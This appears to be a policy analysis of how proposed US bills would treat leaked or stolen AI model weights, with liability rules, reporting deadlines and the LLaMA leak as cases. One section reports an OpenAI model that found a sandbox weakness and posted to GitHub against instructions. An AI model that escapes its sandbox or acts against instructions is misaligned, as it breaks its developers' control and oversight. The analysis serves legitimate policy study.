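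David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such access was "bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use the model. If 5,000 people have access during a hold, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing it, the chance that at least one does is about 39 per cent.

### Meta's LLaMA weights spread

In February 2023 Meta let researchers whom it approved case by case download the weights of LLaMA, a family of four language models. In early March someone posted a link to the weights on the web forum 4chan, and copies quickly spread, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

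Meta shared LLaMA's weights with approved researchers, and someone then leaked them to the public. The developer's responsibility depends on which of these the law treats as a release. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would count Meta's sharing, because the weights left its custody. The FRONTIER Act might exempt that sharing, since Meta said it was meant to help researchers evaluate its models. The leaker would then have made the first unlawful release, although the bill places no general duties on leakers. LLaMA was too small for either bill to cover, but a larger model could leak the same way.

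In a June 2023 letter to Meta about LLaMA, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta "should have known" the model would spread widely (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered alternatives such as hosted access. They also asked for any takedown notices it had sent.

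This is a negligence argument. A company that gives a file to many people with few safeguards can expect one of them to share it. The senators also noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. That suggests a possible motive for tolerating the leak, but the letter contains no evidence that Meta wanted it. Two years later the same senators introduced S. 2938, which has no rule about leaks.

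A partner's staff can leak weights too. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's older models.

### When a thief takes the weights

S. 2938, also before the US Congress, defines deployment as "an action taken by" the developer, which seems to leave out theft. But the bill also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use as a developer. A thief might therefore have a developer's duties after retraining a stolen model and selling it, though not after posting the original file.

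A thief may also keep the weights secret. The public would then have no access to the model, but a foreign intelligence service might, and officials could reasonably worry more about that than about a limited preview.

### An OpenAI model posts to GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that published its work against instructions. OpenAI had given the model a public challenge, to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only to Slack. But the challenge's rules called for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it off the internet, then posted on GitHub.

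The post revealed a training method and its results, but no weights and no way to use OpenAI's model. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other participants had already copied the method. Six successive records in the challenge cited the post. OpenAI paused internal use of the model after this and other incidents, and restored limited access once it had added new monitoring.

The model had therefore not been released. If it had uploaded its own weights, OpenAI could have pointed out that it had forbidden the model to do so. That should not be a complete defence, because the developer decides what an agent can reach, and an agent has no money to pay a fine. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence from Air Canada, which had suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares, and held the airline responsible.

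S. 2938 would leave more room for dispute, because a court would have to decide whether an agent's upload was an action "taken by" the developer. The bill's definition of loss of control includes an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", but the bill uses that definition only to guide the government's tests.

### Reporting a leak within 72 hours

Under the FRONTIER Act, unauthorised access to, or removal of, a model's weights is a "critical safety incident". The developer would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department after learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. A developer that found evidence of theft on day 10 would have to report by day 13. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Missing the 72-hour deadline could cost up to $1 million a day.

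Under the bill's wording, a developer might not have to report an incident like the one involving Mythos, because people who only send questions to a hosted model don't gain access to its weights. Such an incident could count as a "loss of control", which is also reportable, but the bill does not define that phrase.

The bill would also require large developers to publish a safety plan that covers how they protect unpublished weights. They could owe up to $1 million for each day they failed to follow the plan. Reporting a theft would not protect a developer from that fine.

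### Three rules for liability

Suppose a law sets a 30-day hold and a fixed fine of $200 million for breaching it. One developer stages a leak on day 10 by having an executive give the weights to a friend, who posts them anonymously. The developer expects to gain $50 million from the early release. Another developer has strong security, but skilled thieves steal its weights on the same day and publish them.

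| Rule | Developer that stages the leak | Developer robbed despite strong security |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for every leak | Pays $200 million | Pays $200 million |
| Liability only for inadequate security | May pay nothing if its security was otherwise good | Pays nothing if it can satisfy the court |
| No liability after a prompt report | Pays nothing if it reports on time | Pays nothing if it reports on time |

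The simplest rule is to hold the developer liable for every leak, which leaves a developer that can pay with nothing to gain from staging one. But the rule also punishes a developer whose model is stolen, and gives it a reason to hide any theft that has not become public. Suppose the developer hid a theft for 20 days and, if discovered, would owe an extra $20 million for reporting late. It would still expect to save money by staying silent unless it thought the chance of discovery was above about 91 per cent.

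Companies sometimes hide thefts. In 2016, Uber concealed the theft of data about 57 million people and paid the hackers $100,000. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, over the cover-up.

Holding developers liable only when their security is inadequate treats the victim of a theft more fairly, and it can also produce better security. Suppose an upgrade costs $5 million and cuts the chance of theft during the hold from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. If a theft would do $1 billion of harm, the upgrade prevents $20 million of expected harm, so a court should expect the developer to buy it. But if every leak carries the $200 million fine, the upgrade reduces the expected fine by only $4 million, and the developer saves money by not buying it. If adequate security removes the fine, the upgrade saves $6 million in expected fines and is worth buying.

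The rule works only if courts can recognise adequate security. Judges may be too harsh after a theft, when the thieves' route looks obvious, or too lenient if the developer has an impressive written plan. The rule also needs an exception for deliberate leaks, because an executive can use their own access to take weights out of a well-protected system.

Waiving liability for developers that promptly report a leak would give officials the earliest warning. They could then alert the organisations most at risk and ask hosting sites to remove copies. But the waiver would do almost nothing to deter a staged leak, since a developer could publish the model on day 10, report a theft on day 11 and owe nothing.

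The best choice is probably to fine developers for inadequate security and for deliberate leaks, with a separate fine for late reporting. A prompt report could reduce the fine for a security mistake, but it should never excuse a developer that caused the leak on purpose.

### Who has to prove what happened?

In a US civil case, the government normally has to prove that the defendant broke the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would likewise have to show, at a hearing on a provisional order, that adequate evidence supported the order. In a leak case, though, the developer holds most of the evidence, including the records of who copied the weights.

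If officials have only a 10 per cent chance of proving that a leak was staged, the expected fine in the example is $20 million, and the developer still gains from staging it.

A law could raise that chance by presuming that the developer is liable if its model's weights become public during a hold. The developer would have to show that its security was adequate and that its managers had not arranged the leak. It could use access records and the results of outside security tests as evidence. If the records were missing, the presumption would stand.

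That could be unfair to an honest victim, because a skilled thief may erase the records. Developers could protect themselves by sending each day's records to an outside auditor. The presumption should apply only to civil fines, since prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

A developer's behaviour after the leak is weaker evidence of whether it staged the leak. A developer that did might not ask websites to remove the weights, or might have supporting software ready for people who downloaded them. But an honest developer might also decide that trying to get copies removed was hopeless.

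### Can the government punish the leaker?

Under US federal law, a thief can already be imprisoned for up to 10 years for stealing trade secrets, or 15 if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. An employee or partner who passes on weights may also break a contract, although few individuals could pay for the damage.

Before officials can hold a leaker responsible, they have to find them. Analytics India Magazine reported that the person who leaked LLaMA had left a unique identifier in the files, which might have let Meta trace the leaker. The magazine also reported that Meta had taken no visible action in the first few days after the leak. Its account is unconfirmed. Developers could put a unique identifier in each partner's copy, but a careful leaker might remove it.

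An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the friend in the staged leak if the friend knew about the order, because the friend acts in concert with the developer. It would probably not bind a real thief, who acts against the developer's wishes. An executive who wilfully got someone else to break the order could face up to 10 years in prison, but not if the only restriction in force was an automatic hold.

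### Should the hold continue after a leak?

After its LLaMA models leaked, Meta said it would continue to share them only with approved researchers, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told CyberScoop that this was the "worst place of all" because malicious people could get the model while much of the public still could not.

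A hosted release might be safer than the leaked copy, because the developer can block dangerous requests. If the hold continues, people who want the model have more reason to download the unprotected copy.

An official release can still spread a leaked model much further. Stella Biderman, an AI researcher, pointed out that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version of LLaMA. Most people could not run a model with a trillion weights either, but a hosted launch could give millions of them access to it the same day. Officials can also use the rest of the hold to find out what the model can do and warn the people it puts at risk.

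Ending the hold automatically after a leak would reward developers for staging one. During a 30-day hold, a developer could have a friend post the weights on day 10, then open its paid service on day 11. If the hold continues until day 30, the developer can't sell the model in the meantime, so it gains less from staging a leak. A developer that didn't stage the leak waits at most another 20 days, which it had already agreed to do.

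If the weights become public, officials could immediately let organisations that defend important systems use the hosted model, while keeping the general launch on hold. They could end the hold early if they conclude that the official version would add little risk and that the developer did not cause the leak. If a thief has the weights but has not published them, or if outsiders have gained only hosted access, the hold still keeps the model from almost everyone and should last its full term.
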